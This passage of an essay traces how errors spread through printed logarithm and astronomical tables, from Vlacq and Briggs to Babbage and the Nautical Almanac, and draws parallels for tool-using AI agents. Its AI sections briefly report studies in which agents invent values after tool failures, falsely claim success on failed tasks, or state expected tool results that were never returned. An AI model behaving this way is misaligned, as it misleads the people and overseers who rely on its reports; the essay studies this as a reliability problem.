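# How errors spread through trusted reference tables, and what this implies for AI agents that rely on tools

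## Relying on answers one cannot inspect: printed tables and AI tools

A mathematical table lists values that someone has worked out in advance so that others can look them up. The Whipple Museum's *Tables* traces keeping records in columns and rows to Mesopotamia in the third millennium BCE, where people used them to account for goods and livestock. From the early seventeenth century until the 1970s, when electronic calculators became cheap, people used tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions for much of the serious arithmetic in navigation, astronomy, surveying and engineering. Few users could check a table. If a printed digit was wrong, the user's result was wrong too, and usually nothing on the page showed the mistake.

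AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software, such as a calculator, a search engine or another model. They rely on the answers much as people relied on printed tables, usually without being able to see how the answers were produced. Table makers and users worked on this problem for about three centuries and left records of which checks caught errors and which missed them. Some of what they learned applies to agents, though probably not all of it.

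### What a logarithm table did

The common logarithm of a number is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give that number. Since 100 is 10², log 100 is 2. Multiplying two powers of 10 adds their exponents, so anyone with a table of logarithms can multiply two numbers by looking up their logarithms, adding them, and finding the number whose logarithm is the sum.

Lobben (1910), in *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook*, multiplies 81 by 65 this way. The two logarithms add up to 3.721398. The digits after the decimal point lead back to 5265 in the table, and the 3 in front means that the answer has four digits before its own decimal point. Now suppose that the printer had set a single digit of log 65 wrongly, a 3 in place of a 2:

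| | Correct entry | One wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| log 81 | 1.908485 | 1.908485 |
| log 65 | 1.812913 | 1.813913 |
| Sum | 3.721398 | 3.722398 |
| Product | 5265 | 5277 |

The false entry is still in order, between log 64 (1.806180) and log 66 (1.819544). The addition is correct, and the reverse look-up gives an ordinary number. A rough estimate of 80 × 65 = 5200 fits the right and wrong answers about equally well, because they differ by only 12, or 0.2%.

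A user who doubts an answer can quickly check its last digit. The product of 81 and 65, for example, must end in 5 because 1 × 5 is 5. But this check works only on whole numbers with every digit kept. *Short Examples*, an online set of worked calculations, multiplies 38,900 by 0.792 with five-figure logarithms and gets 30,809. The exact product is 30,808.8, so rounding has removed the digit the user would check.

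### Why nobody recomputed the entries

The users were many and varied. *The calculating engine* (1834), an article in the *Edinburgh Review*, lists surveyors, architects, carpenters, miners and engineers, and adds the tables of interest and annuities that commerce and life insurance needed. (Project Gutenberg catalogues the article under the name of the mathematician Charles Babbage, whose calculating machine it promotes. The historian Doron Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, attributes it to the lecturer Dionysius Lardner, who got most of the technical material from Babbage.)

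Navigators needed the most tables. To find a longitude, a ship's officer could measure the angle between the moon and a star, look up the Greenwich time at which the almanac predicted that angle, and compare that with the time on board. By Lardner's count, predictions for a hundred stars required at least a thousand tables. Navigators never saw many of the tables used to produce an almanac. Lardner also took forty volumes of tables at random from one private library and counted more than 3,700 errors listed in the volumes' own corrections.

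Recomputing a doubtful entry was possible in principle. Roegel (2011), in *A reconstruction of the tables of Briggs' Arithmetica logarithmica (1624)*, sets out how the English mathematician Henry Briggs made the first extensive table of common logarithms. Briggs took the square root of 10, then the square root of the result, and went on until he had taken 54 roots, working to about 32 decimal places. Each root halves the logarithm, so he knew the logarithm of every number in the chain. By the end the roots were so close to 1 that the logarithm had become proportional to the excess over 1:

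log(1 + r) ≈ αr, with α ≈ 0.434294

To find log 2, Briggs started from 2¹⁰ = 1024, divided by 1000, and took 47 successive square roots of 1.024. The last root exceeded 1 by about 1.685 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying this excess by α, and then by 2⁴⁷ to undo the roots, gave log 1.024 ≈ 0.0103. Adding 3 gave log 1024, and a tenth of that is log 2, or 0.30103. Log 5 then followed as 1 − log 2. Log 65 also required a separate calculation of log 13, since 65 = 5 × 13. Briggs made one mistake among his 54 roots, but it happened to have no consequences.

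A navigator who wanted only six decimals could have stopped much sooner, but recomputing log 65 would still have taken far longer than multiplying 81 by 65 on paper. People bought tables to avoid multiplications like that one.

Publishers mostly did not recompute the tables either. More than a hundred logarithm tables of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries drew wholly or partly on the work of Briggs and two Dutchmen, Adriaen Vlacq and Ezechiel de Decker. Briggs had left a gap between 20,000 and 90,000, which the two Dutchmen filled. According to van Poelje's *Adriaen Vlacq and Ezechiel de Decker*, nobody undertook extensive new calculations between the 1620s and the 1780s. Tens of thousands of copies of the small "Vlacq" tables must have circulated in the eighteenth century, and some of Vlacq's errors stayed in print for nearly two hundred years.

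### What an agent gets back from a tool

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program, often called a harness, that scans the text for requests in an agreed format, such as a search query or code to run. The harness runs the tool and adds the result, called the tool return, to the model's input as more text. The model then either makes another request or writes its final answer.

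A tool's return reaches the model as text among other text, and a real return can be hard to tell from an expected one. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong runs of proprietary models in which no tool call took place. In 462 of them, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in a single output. The harness prioritized the final answer and stopped before the tool ran, and the answer stated the result the model had expected.

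How much an agent can see depends on the tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three common kinds of tool. A web search gave the agent up to five results, each with a title, an address and some content. A sub-agent, a second model that handles part of the job, gave it a five-sentence summary of a document but not the document itself. A code executor gave it whatever the program printed.

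A program's output is the least opaque case, since an agent often writes the program itself, though it cannot see the machine that runs it. An agent can read the address of a page in its search results, but it seldom learns where the page's writer found a figure. It can check the claims in a summary only against the model's existing knowledge. Many companies keep their tools' code private, and reading every source in full would take up the time the tool is meant to save.

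Lobben's handbook supplies a small example. The digital library Project Runeberg offers a machine-read text of the page that multiplies 81 by 65, and nobody has proofread it. A few lines above the multiplication, this text gives 7055 as the number that belongs to the digits 883945. The rest of the worked example shows that the right number is 7655. A search tool that returned only the sentence containing the error would pass on 7055 with no sign that it was wrong.

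### Six terms

The vocabulary below applies equally to a printed entry and to a tool return.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | A wrong value that arrives in the normal form, with no error message | A table prints 1.813913 for log 65 |
| Shared error | The same wrong value in two sources, because one copied the other or one cause misled both | Several editors copied 9768999 for the number 9482, where correct rounding gives 9769000 (van Poelje) |
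| Independent computation | Working out the same value again without sharing sources, method or staff with the first calculation | A second office finds log 65 by another formula and never sees the first office's figures |
| Cheap check | A test of an answer that costs much less than producing the answer again | 81 × 65 must end in 5, so 5277 is wrong |
| Fallback | What the user still has after rejecting an answer | An agent discards a search result and answers from what the model learned in training |
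| False alarm | A check that rejects a correct value | An agent rejects a true report of an election because its training data name the previous winner |

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a tool's failure honestly when they are explicitly notified of it. Across the prompts tested, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, and the rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure.

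A sub-agent can also introduce a silent error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the state of the system on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents designed to announce when they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. In those cases, an agent that had delegated the task would have received a message that it was done.

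### How far the comparison goes

Printed tables and AI tools are most alike in what the user sees. Hutton's *Mathematical tables* gives the logarithm of 2 as 30102 99956 63981 19521, in a column of similar entries. The digits don't show how they were calculated, and a wrong digit looks exactly like a right one. The same is true of a number returned by a code executor. A single table or tool also serves many users, so one error can spoil the work of people who have no contact with each other.

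The comparison between printed tables and AI tools is weaker when it comes to correcting errors. A logarithm table stayed the same for decades and anyone could buy a copy, so a reader who found an error could tell the publisher and other readers could confirm it. Swade criticizes Lardner's alarming count of errors for ignoring how decades, and sometimes centuries, of use gradually removed errors from the tables. Lardner's own article partly supports this point, since it reports that a single reader found more than a thousand errors in the first edition of the tables that Britain's Board of Longitude issued to navigators. Tool outputs get much less of this scrutiny. A search engine may give different results tomorrow, and a model may answer the same question differently on the next call. A false value may reach only one agent, once, and unless someone logs it, a second reader can't check it.

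Not all tables stayed fixed, however. The moon tables behind Britain's *Nautical Almanac* were replaced by better ones in 1776, after ten years of use, and an improved set of 1806 lasted only six years. Agents face the same problem with facts about the world. Of the 418 questions that Yang and colleagues used for web search, 144 have answers that change quickly. Checking against last year's value would reject some correct answers to these questions, which cannot happen with log 65 because its value never changes.

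Prior knowledge is another difference, and may be the more important one. A navigator who looked up a seven-figure logarithm had no prior idea of its last four digits, but a model can often answer correctly without a tool. In the same experiments, the models working without tools correctly answered an average of 85.3% of the arithmetic problems and 54.7% of the factual questions. An agent can therefore check a tool's output against its own answer, although agents often drop a correct answer when a tool contradicts it.

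The history can help a user who cannot inspect a source decide what to check and whether the check is worthwhile. Checking takes effort, and it can also introduce errors. Suppose that 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and that a check catches 9 of them but also rejects 2% of the correct ones. The user must then turn to a fallback for about 29 answers, 20 of which were correct. If the fallback is wrong more than about 31% of the time, the check introduces more errors than it removes. Suppose also that the fallback is a model's own knowledge, and that it is as reliable on the rejected items as on the rest. At the averages above, the check would reduce errors on the arithmetic problems, where the models were wrong about 15% of the time, and increase them on the factual questions, where the models were wrong about 45% of the time.

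## 1596 to 1834: errors copied from table to table

### How one Dutch table became the common source

When Briggs published his logarithms in 1624, he invited others to calculate the 70,000 still missing. Adriaen Vlacq, a young man from a merchant family in Gouda, read the book the following year and decided to publish a complete table for the European market. Van Poelje traces the project through notaries' records. Within one week of December 1625, Vlacq obtained a ten-year copyright, hired the arithmetic teacher Ezechiel de Decker to do the calculations, and engaged a printer. A year later de Decker had still not finished, so Vlacq had a notary summon him to complete the work by May 1627. The table was ready that October. De Decker wanted to publish it in his own book, but that book never reached the public, and its only known copy was found in 1920. Vlacq included the printed tables in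 his *Arithmetica logarithmica* of 1628 and did not mention de Decker.

The new table gave logarithms to ten decimal places for every whole number up to 100,000. This was more than most users needed, so later editors had little reason to calculate anything. They could take Vlacq's figures, correct the mistakes they knew about, and shorten them to a handier seven places. Campbell-Kelly (1987), in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)*, finds that for nearly three centuries every published set of logarithm tables was derived from Briggs and Vlacq, directly or through other tables. A French government office and the Edinburgh calculator Edward Sang each computed a large table afresh, but both stayed in manuscript.

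The Dutch part of the table was less reliable than Briggs's, and Sang measured by how much. His *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms* (1874) explains that Briggs had worked to fourteen places. Cutting his logarithms to ten left four spare digits, which almost always settle how to round the tenth. For the missing 70,000 numbers, the Dutch worked to only twelve places to save labour. With only two spare digits, a small error could cause the last printed digit to be rounded the wrong way.

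A small mistake in the working could change the last printed digit of a logarithm. The sixth to fifteenth decimals of the logarithm of 25707 are 13975 50452, so the ten-figure value should end in 13976, but Vlacq printed 13975. In twelve-place working the two spare digits are 50, and a mistake of one unit can make them 49, which rounds down. Other errors cannot be explained by so small a mistake. For 20645 the same decimals are 48872 10721, yet Vlacq has 48873, so either the working was off by at least 39 units in the twelfth place or somebody rounded it wrongly. Sang adds that in the Dutch method a mistake in one logarithm did not cause a visible contradiction further on.

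Sang had recomputed the logarithms of all numbers from 100,000 to 320,000. The logarithm of every tenth number between 200,000 and 300,000 has the same decimals as one of Vlacq's between 20,000 and 30,000, which gave 10,000 entries to compare. Sang found 42 errors among them, 40 in the last figure and two misprints. At that rate the whole Dutch part would contain nearly 300. Sang thought 42 errors were very few for a calculation of this kind, but a great many for users to have missed over two and a half centuries.

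A reader could have found six of the 42 errors without calculating. For example, 20280 is ten times 2028, so their logarithms must have the same decimals, but Vlacq's book gives decimals ending in 79507 for 2028 and 79506 for 20280. Georg Vega's 1794 edition, the first that claimed to revise the table, still has all forty last-figure errors, including those six.

### Six errors in twenty tables

In the 1820s Thomas Colby, who directed the Ordnance Survey of Ireland, wanted about 250 copies of a seven-figure table that was accurate and that surveyors could use outdoors. According to Campbell-Kelly, he encouraged Charles Babbage to produce one. Babbage did not calculate it. He had a respected French table, by Callet, set in type again and compared with others. The comparison turned up six errors that several apparently unrelated tables had in common. Babbage, in *Notice respecting some errors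 common to many tables of logarithms* (1827), reported them to the Astronomical Society of London. Roegel (2012), in *Vlacq's tables in Chinese*, gives the false and the correct values, which in ordinary numerals are:

| Number | Vlacq's logarithm | Correct logarithm | Vlacq's value cut to seven places | Correct seven-place value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24626 | 4.3913939751 | 4.3913938751 | 4.3913940 | 4.3913939 |
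| 38962 | 4.5906413420 | 4.5906412420 | 4.5906413 | 4.5906412 |
| 57628 | 4.7606335875 | 4.7606335475 | 4.7606336 | 4.7606335 |
| 57629 | 4.7606410436 | 4.7606410836 | 4.7606410 | 4.7606411 |
| 63747 | 4.8044597412 | 4.8044597512 | 4.8044597 | 4.8044598 |
| 67951 | 4.8321958424 | 4.8321958524 | 4.8321958 | 4.8321959 |

Most of Vlacq's errors were in the ninth or tenth place, so an editor who shortened the table to seven places usually removed them too. These six errors changed the seventh figure.

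Lardner lists nineteen sets of tables that had all six errors: thirteen published in London between 1633 and 1822, two from Paris, and one each from Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. The Gouda set was presumably Vlacq's own, the earliest in which the errors occur. Only Vega's tables and the more recent printings of Callet were free of them. A twentieth set with the same six errors was in the library of the Royal Society. It was in Chinese numerals and had no title page, preface or mention of a source.

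Matching correct values are no evidence of copying, because everyone who calculates log 2 properly gets the same digits. Matching errors are better evidence, because a value can be wrong in many ways. A single wrong digit in a ten-figure entry can be in any of ten places and have any of nine values, which makes 90 possible errors. Suppose that a second person, working alone, is careless enough to make an error of this kind in one entry in a hundred. The chance of repeating one particular error by accident is then 1 in 9,000, and the chance of repeating six particular errors is about 1 in 5 × 10²³.

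That figure overstates the certainty, because some mistakes are more likely than others. People who calculate separately sometimes get the same wrong result, and a doubtful last digit can only be rounded up or down. The pair at 57628 and 57629 is the strongest evidence of the six. The 4 of one logarithm has been swapped with the 8 of the other, and no mathematical difficulty would lead two people to make that swap independently.

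Babbage concluded that the Chinese tables came from Vlacq's and called this conclusion "irresistible". Documents that Roegel collects support it. A copy in Paris has a handwritten note by the Jesuit Ignatius Kögler, dated Beijing, February 1721. Antoine Gaubil, the missionary who sent the London copy, wrote in 1742 that Europeans in Beijing had directed work on the Chinese logarithms. Vega had named Vlacq as the source in print in 1794, so Babbage may have known the answer before making the comparison. Roegel also compared the last two digits of 19 entries in the Chinese volume of trigonometric logarithms with Vlacq's trigonometric table of 1633. Twelve are wrong, each in the same way in both books.

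Shared errors are less useful for showing who copied from whom. Briggs misprinted log 80, Vlacq repeated the misprint, and the Chinese tables have it too. That entry alone might suggest that the Jesuits worked from Briggs. Telling the two possible sources apart requires errors that only one of them contains. The six errors meet this requirement because they all fall in the range that Briggs left out.

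A table's misprints can be better evidence of its origin than its editor's account. In 1658 the English mathematician John Newton published an eight-figure table. Sang compared the figures and found Vlacq's misprints in it, which suggests that Newton's figures came from Vlacq. Newton's preface sneered at "Vlaq the Dutchman", and his introduction described a way to compute logarithms, which could lead readers to think he had used it.

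A table without the known errors may also be a copy. Vega's table has none of the six errors Babbage used as a test, but the forty last-figure errors Sang found show that Vega copied it from Vlacq's. Vega had published a long list of corrections to Vlacq, which removed errors that could have revealed the source and left only those nobody knew about.

The same can happen with the sources an AI agent consults. If several web pages copied a figure from one another and one later fixed an obvious error in it, the pages would look more independent than they are.

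### An error whose cause is no longer on the page

In Vlacq's time printers set every digit as a separate piece of metal and inked the type by dabbing it with balls. Lardner traces the errors at 57628 and 57629 to the inking. The two logarithms stand one above the other in the column, and their last five figures should be 35475 and 10836. Lardner inferred from the figures alone that a loose 4 and a loose 8 stuck to the inking balls and came out, and that the pressmen put each back in the other's place, so the page now had 35875 and 10436. He proposed checking surviving copies of the 1628 edition, because those printed before the accident should have the right digits.

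An editor who wants seven places drops the last three figures and rounds:

| | Correct ending | Rounded | Vlacq's ending | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log 57628 | 35 475 | 35 | 35 875 | 36 |
| log 57629 | 10 836 | 11 | 10 436 | 10 |

Sixteen later sets of seven-figure tables have 36 and 10. The misplaced 8 and 4 do not appear in them, because the editors dropped those figures when they rounded from ten figures to seven. The editors had rounded a false number correctly, so a reader who doubted the 36 could find the cause only by checking the ten-figure table. Seven-figure tables usually did not say which ten-figure table they came from.

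Babbage's method missed at least one error of the same kind. Sang had offered a copy of his new seven-figure table to anyone who could find a mistake in it. In *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms* (1872), he reports that a Dr Whitcom of Milwaukee found one at log 52943. Vlacq had printed the last five figures as 85868 instead of 85468, so the value rounded to seven figures became .7238086 instead of .7238085. Sang had calculated only the logarithms above 100,000, so he had not calculated this one. He then found the same error, by then 244 years old, in the tables of Sherwin, Taylor, Callet, Hutton and Shortrede, and in the 1841 printing of Babbage.

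Babbage had been careful. Campbell-Kelly describes nine readings of the proofs, in whole or in part, against the tables of Callet, Hutton, Vega, Briggs, Gardiner and Taylor, with a new set of readers for the last one. The printer went bankrupt partway through, and Colby supervised some of the reading from a tent on an Irish mountain. Despite these difficulties, the readers caught 32 errors just before the printer cast the pages as solid metal plates, and another eight afterwards.

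These readings were well suited to finding the new typesetter's errors, but less so to finding errors already in the older tables. Callet, Hutton and Taylor all have the same false value for log 52943. The proofs of that entry were read once against Callet, once against Hutton and twice against Taylor, so those four readings could only confirm the error. Reading against Briggs's original could not help, because 52943 lies in the gap that Briggs never filled. More readings against the same tables would have taken more work and found nothing new at that entry.

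### Corrections that readers never received

Even after an error was found, it remained in the copies already sold, where it could go on causing trouble for a long time. One example is the *Opus Palatinum*, a huge collection of trigonometric tables that the astronomer Georg Joachim Rheticus began and Valentinus Otho published in 1596, more than twenty years after Rheticus's death. Roegel (2011), in *A reconstruction of the tables of Pitiscus' Thesaurus mathematicus (1613)*, reports that its first cotangent, for an angle of 10 seconds, is printed as 20626.4670574694. The correct value is 20626.4806085492, so the printed one is wrong from the second decimal place onward.

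Rheticus had obtained such values from the sines, which he had not calculated to enough places. The cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine, and for so small an angle the cosine is almost exactly 1. Rounded to ten decimals, the sine of 10 seconds is 0.0000484814, and 1 divided by that number is 20626.467, which matches the false entry. The rounding had changed the sine by about a third of a unit in its tenth decimal, but dividing by such a small number greatly magnified the change. The sines increase with the angles, so the error shrinks and is gone by the 86th page.

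The mathematician Adrianus Romanus discovered the fault using a formula that connects entries within the table:

sec a + tan a = tan(a/2 + 45°)

The cosecant and cotangent of 20 seconds must add up to the cotangent of 10 seconds, so Romanus could check the table with a few additions, without a better table to compare it with. Bartholomäus Pitiscus then recalculated the sines up to 7° to twenty places, and the 86 corrected pages appeared in 1607. Lardner says this was thirteen years after the original work, but his own dates, 1596 and 1607, are eleven years apart, and Roegel gives the same two years.

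The new pages went only into the copies that remained, and comparatively few had them. According to Lardner, the Berlin table maker J. C. Schulze reprinted the entire faulty part in 1778 because the Berlin Academy library's copy was uncorrected. Lardner prints none of Schulze's figures as evidence. If he is right, the error came back into print 171 years after Pitiscus corrected it. A reader choosing between two copies by their looks would probably have chosen the uncorrected one, because the corrected pages are on poorer paper and in worn type. The words *basis* and *hypothenusa* are also swapped at the foot of page 7, a mistake that the uncorrected copies do not have.

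Lists of corrections could also contain errors themselves. The Board of Longitude's tables for correcting the measured distance between the moon and a star came with seven folio pages listing more than eleven hundred errors, and readers found a considerable number of mistakes in those pages too.

Lardner's best-known example concerns the large tables that Taylor published in 1792. A French calculator had completed a similar work without knowing of Taylor's, and a comparison of the printed tables with the French manuscript found 19 errors in Taylor. Britain's *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 listed them, including a logarithm of a cosine that ended in 3398 instead of 3298. The *Almanac* for 1833 then changed the angle given for that logarithm from 4°18′3″ to 14°18′2″. Lardner objected that this introduced a new and much bigger error, because the right angle was 14°18′3″. He wrote that the *Almanac*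 for 1836, which had not yet appeared, would have to print an "ERRATUM of the ERRATUM of the ERRATA" of Taylor's logarithms.

Lardner was mistaken about the angle, however. Such tables add 10 to each logarithm to avoid negative numbers, and in that form the logarithm of the cosine is 9.9863298 for 14°18′2″ and 9.9863292 for 14°18′3″. The ending 3298 therefore belongs to 14°18′2″, as the *Almanac* had said in 1833. If the editors had followed Lardner's advice, they would have spoiled a correction that was by then right. Anyone with Taylor's book could have checked which of the two entries ended in 3398. When an erratum quotes both the false value and the true one, the reader can confirm the place before changing anything.

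### How much harm the errors did

Lardner's total of more than 3,700 acknowledged errors in forty volumes averages about 92 a volume. He also reports that the astronomer Francis Baily found more than five hundred errors in the tables of the sun and moon long used to calculate the *Nautical Almanac*, and that someone who recalculated one page of a multiplication table by Hutton found about forty. Lardner argues that errors are so hard to spot on a page of solid figures that, for each one found, a great many must remain.

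A count of this kind treats every wrong digit alike, whatever its effect. An error of one unit in the seventh decimal of a logarithm changes the resulting number by about 0.23 parts in a million. For a surveyor working out a distance of 100 kilometres, that is just over two centimetres. The six famous errors from Vlacq are all of this size. The 19 in Taylor's tables, measured in the same unit, are mostly much larger:

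| Size of the error in the seventh decimal | Effect on a distance of 100 km | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2.3 cm | The six errors copied from Vlacq |
| 3 units | 7 cm | One of Taylor's 19 |
| 10 units | 23 cm | Six of Taylor's 19 |
| 100 units | 2.3 m | Nine of Taylor's 19 |
| 1,000 units | 23 m | Three of Taylor's 19 |

Because of rounding, even a correct entry can be off by up to half a unit in the last digit. The true logarithm of 57628 lies 0.475 of a unit above the correct seven-figure entry and 0.525 of a unit below the false one, so someone using a table with the false entry was hardly worse off. Errors like this are excellent evidence of copying, but they did almost no damage.

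The larger errors could matter, especially when someone worked backwards from a logarithm to an angle. Taylor's false cosine near 14°18′ would give an angle wrong by about 19 seconds, which would put a latitude out by nearly 600 metres. The same error in the measured angle between the moon and a star would put the longitude out by eight or nine nautical miles at the equator, because the moon moves through the stars about 27 times more slowly than the earth turns. But few users would ever have met the error. A table of sines and tangents for every second from 0° to 90° has 648,000 entries, so 19 errors amount to about one in 34,000.

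Swade thinks Lardner overstated the problem, and the origin of Lardner's article gives some reason to agree. The article grew out of lectures on Babbage's calculating machine that Lardner gave in the industrial cities of northern England in early 1834. The societies that invited him had objected that the subject was too hard for a popular audience, so he played down the mathematics and presented the errors in the tables as a scandal. Swade also reports that leading experts, including the English astronomer George Biddell Airy, rejected the machine as a way of making tables. But they were judging the machine's usefulness, and Airy could have rejected it even if he thought the existing tables were unreliable.

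Swade's point that errors were gradually corrected as people used the tables is a stronger objection to Lardner's count. Once printers could cast a page as a solid plate, they could fix one digit without disturbing the others, so a table could improve with every printing. Sang mentions a small five-figure table by the French astronomer Lalande that many thousands of people had used for seventy years without finding an error.

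Long use often failed to correct errors in the last figure. Vlacq's last-figure errors remained for two and a half centuries, and Babbage's table has a similar history. It came out in 1827, and publishers reprinted it into the twentieth century. Babbage took the logarithms above 100,000 from Callet, who, as Roegel notes, never troubled about the accuracy of the last figure. According to Campbell-Kelly, James Henderson was probably the first to record, in 1926, that this part had many errors. A later comparison with a more accurate table found 450 errors of one unit in the last figure and two serious errors.

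This is probably because users report the errors they notice. A surveyor whose triangle fails to close has a reason to recheck the working and may come to suspect the table. If a last digit is wrong by one, the triangle still closes without a noticeable difference. Lardner and Swade could therefore both be right about different errors. Those that mattered most to users were also the most likely to be found, while small ones could remain for centuries and still be numerous. Some large errors also lasted, such as the two serious ones in Babbage's table, perhaps because few people ever needed those entries.

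Popular histories often blame faulty tables for shipwrecks. Such a story would have helped Lardner's argument, but he names no ship in his long catalogue of errors. To prove that a table caused a wreck, an investigator would need the officer's calculations, the edition of the table on board, and a false entry that the officer had used, and would have to rule out a bad observation, an unknown current or a wrong chart. Those papers would often have gone down with the ship, so tables may have caused wrecks even though Lardner names none.

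## 1767 to 1834: calculating everything twice

Comparing two tables cannot expose an error that both copied. A stronger test is to have two people calculate each value separately and accept it only if they agree. From the 1760s the British government paid for this test every year, and in the 1790s the French government paid for it on a much larger scale. It caught most careless slips but let some wrong values through, because the same thing can mislead two people who never see each other's figures.

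### Maskelyne's computers and comparers

The first *Nautical Almanac*, for 1767, gave the moon's distance from other bodies every three hours throughout the year, to a nominal precision of one second of arc, according to MacTutor's *Nevil Maskelyne*. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, did not have the staff at Greenwich to calculate distances for 2,920 moments a year. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) describes how he instead set up a network of people, then known as computers, who worked at home in different parts of Britain. He gave them step-by-step instructions and printed forms that showed what to look up in which of fourteen books of tables. Each month's calculations had a computer, an "anti-computer" and a comparer who checked the results.

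Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards, an 18th-century woman who worked for decades* lists the staff for a whole year: two computers for the first six months, two for the second, and one comparer, who also corrected the mistakes. During the Napoleonic Wars the Board of Longitude raised the pay to £225 for computing a full almanac and £250 for comparing one. At those rates, two sets of calculations and a comparison cost £700. A single unchecked set would have cost £225, so about two thirds of the money paid for checking.

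The comparer could see whether two sets of figures matched, but they would match whether both computers had calculated correctly or one had copied from the other. The computers lived far apart, which made copying harder, but Maskelyne could not watch them work. In 1773 he hired John Edwards, a preacher and amateur astronomer, who earned six pounds and five shillings for each month of tables. When Edwards died in 1784, his widow Mary asked to continue in her own name. She had done nearly all the work since he was hired, so for eleven years the Board had been paying him for her calculations. Her tables were good, and she was soon computing a full year at a time.

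In 1809 the comparer, Malachy Hitchins, died. Until the Board found a permanent replacement, Mary Edwards compared six months of each almanac while still computing six months. Presumably she didn't compare the months she had computed, since she would have been checking her own work.

Even honest computers who never met used the same instructions and the same fourteen books. In a published letter of 1822 to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, Babbage said he thought errors in astronomical tables were especially dangerous "because independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors." A friend had shown him a copy of the French tables of the sun and moon with more than five hundred corrections, mostly of printers' errors. On the fourth page Babbage opened, they noticed another error.

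If one of the books gave a wrong position for the sun, both computers would copy it at the same step. Even if they did everything after that correctly, the comparer would receive two identical wrong results. A third computer using the same book would get the same wrong result.

Duplicates can also be lost together. In the 1820s Babbage had two people independently calculate most of the tables for a book on life insurance. Campbell-Kelly quotes him admitting that both copies then disappeared together, so he had to have the tables calculated again.

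### Prony's three tiers

In 1791, the engineer Gaspard de Prony began the large table that a French government office calculated afresh but never published. He intended it as a monument to the new metric system. Prony had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small step, and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins" (quoted in Daston).

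Babbage's letter describes the staff. Five or six leading mathematicians, Prony among them, chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators turned the formulas into numbers. Sixty to eighty others, few of whom knew more than basic arithmetic, then completed the tables by adding and subtracting. Lardner puts this last group at nearly a hundred.

Square numbers show how addition alone can fill a table. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 go up by 3, 5 and 7, and these steps go up by 2 each time. Someone who knows only the starting numbers 1, 3 and 2 can therefore continue the table without multiplying: 1 + 3 = 4, then 3 + 2 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, then 5 + 2 = 7 and 9 + 7 = 16. Logarithms follow a more complex pattern, so Prony's computers had to track five levels of differences instead of two. The skilled calculators supplied new starting numbers every 200 entries.

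At least two people worked out every number, and the skilled calculators compared the results. This suited long chains of additions because an error in one sum carries into the sums that follow. Once two columns differ, they usually keep differing, so the person comparing them has many chances to notice. Lardner adds that the human computers who understood nothing beyond addition made the fewest errors, perhaps because they had no reason to depart from the instructions.

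Comparison was a poorer check on the starting numbers. If both computers received the same wrong starting number, they could add correctly and still return the same wrong column. The skilled calculators could have caught this by checking that each column, when continued, reached the next starting number, which they had worked out separately. Neither Babbage nor Lardner mentions whether they did.

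The finished tables filled seventeen folio volumes. Babbage estimated that the logarithms of numbers alone contained about eight million figures. A printer had begun work on the tables when the revolutionary paper currency collapsed and he could no longer fulfil his contract.

### The same wrong answer from separate people

Lardner reports that on many occasions three or more of Prony's computers worked separately and returned the same wrong number. He doesn't say which entries were wrong or why. He was also writing to promote a machine that would replace human computers, so his report is weak evidence of how often this happened. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) records that William Stratford, who ran the *Nautical Almanac* from 1831, had seen similar cases there more than once.

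One case is much better documented, because Francis Baily, who discovered it, published an account. The Astronomical Society had two people separately calculate its catalogue of stars, and Stratford carefully compared the results. Both people got the same wrong value for the right ascension (east–west position) of the star χ Cephei, and Stratford did not notice the error. A discrepancy later made Baily suspect the entry, so he recalculated it and got the same wrong number. He happened to notice that he had made the same mistake only when he went over his working a second time.

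Three people had now made the same mistake, and a fourth had failed to catch it. Baily already suspected an error, perhaps because the position disagreed with an observation or another catalogue, but recalculating it did not at first help him. Lardner does not identify the mistake, but the fact that it appeared in three separate calculations suggests that something in the problem made it likely. This could have been an unclear instruction, or a step that had to be done differently for χ Cephei than for most stars.

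A simple calculation shows why such cases matter so much. Suppose that a table has 100,000 entries, and that each of two computers gets 1% of them wrong through careless slips. If the slips are independent, both computers will be wrong on 1 entry in 10,000. Suppose also that two wrong results are identical one time in ten. The computers will then agree on a wrong value once in 100,000 entries:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001

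A common cause, such as a misprint in a book that everyone uses, could also lead every computer to the same wrong value on one entry in 1,000. The computers would then agree on 100 wrong entries in the table.

| Wrong values accepted in 100,000 entries | Careless slips only | Slips and a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One computer, unchecked | 1,000 | about 1,100 |
| Two computers who agree | 1 | about 101 |
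| Three computers who agree | 0.001 | about 100 |

In one person's unchecked work, the common cause produces about one error in eleven, so a supervisor might reasonably ignore it. But it produces about 99% of the errors that remain after two people's results are compared, and hiring a third computer removes almost none of these. Lardner recommended that the two computers use different methods, which helps if the method causes the error but not if both methods begin with the same misprinted number.

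Under the same assumptions, coincidence is an unlikely explanation for χ Cephei. When two computers agree on a wrong value, a common cause is about 100 times as likely as coincidence. A third person working independently would repeat their mistake by chance only once in 1,000 attempts, whereas a common cause would make that person repeat it. Baily's first recalculation therefore raises the odds to about 100,000 to 1 in favor of a common cause. The error rates are invented, but even if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred, coincidence would still be the less likely explanation.

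A supervisor who sees only the agreed results cannot tell which column of the table applies, because agreement looks the same in both. Engineers later had the same problem with duplicate computer programs, and it also arises when an AI agent asks two models the same question and both were trained on the same faulty page.

### What a French manuscript revealed about Taylor's tables

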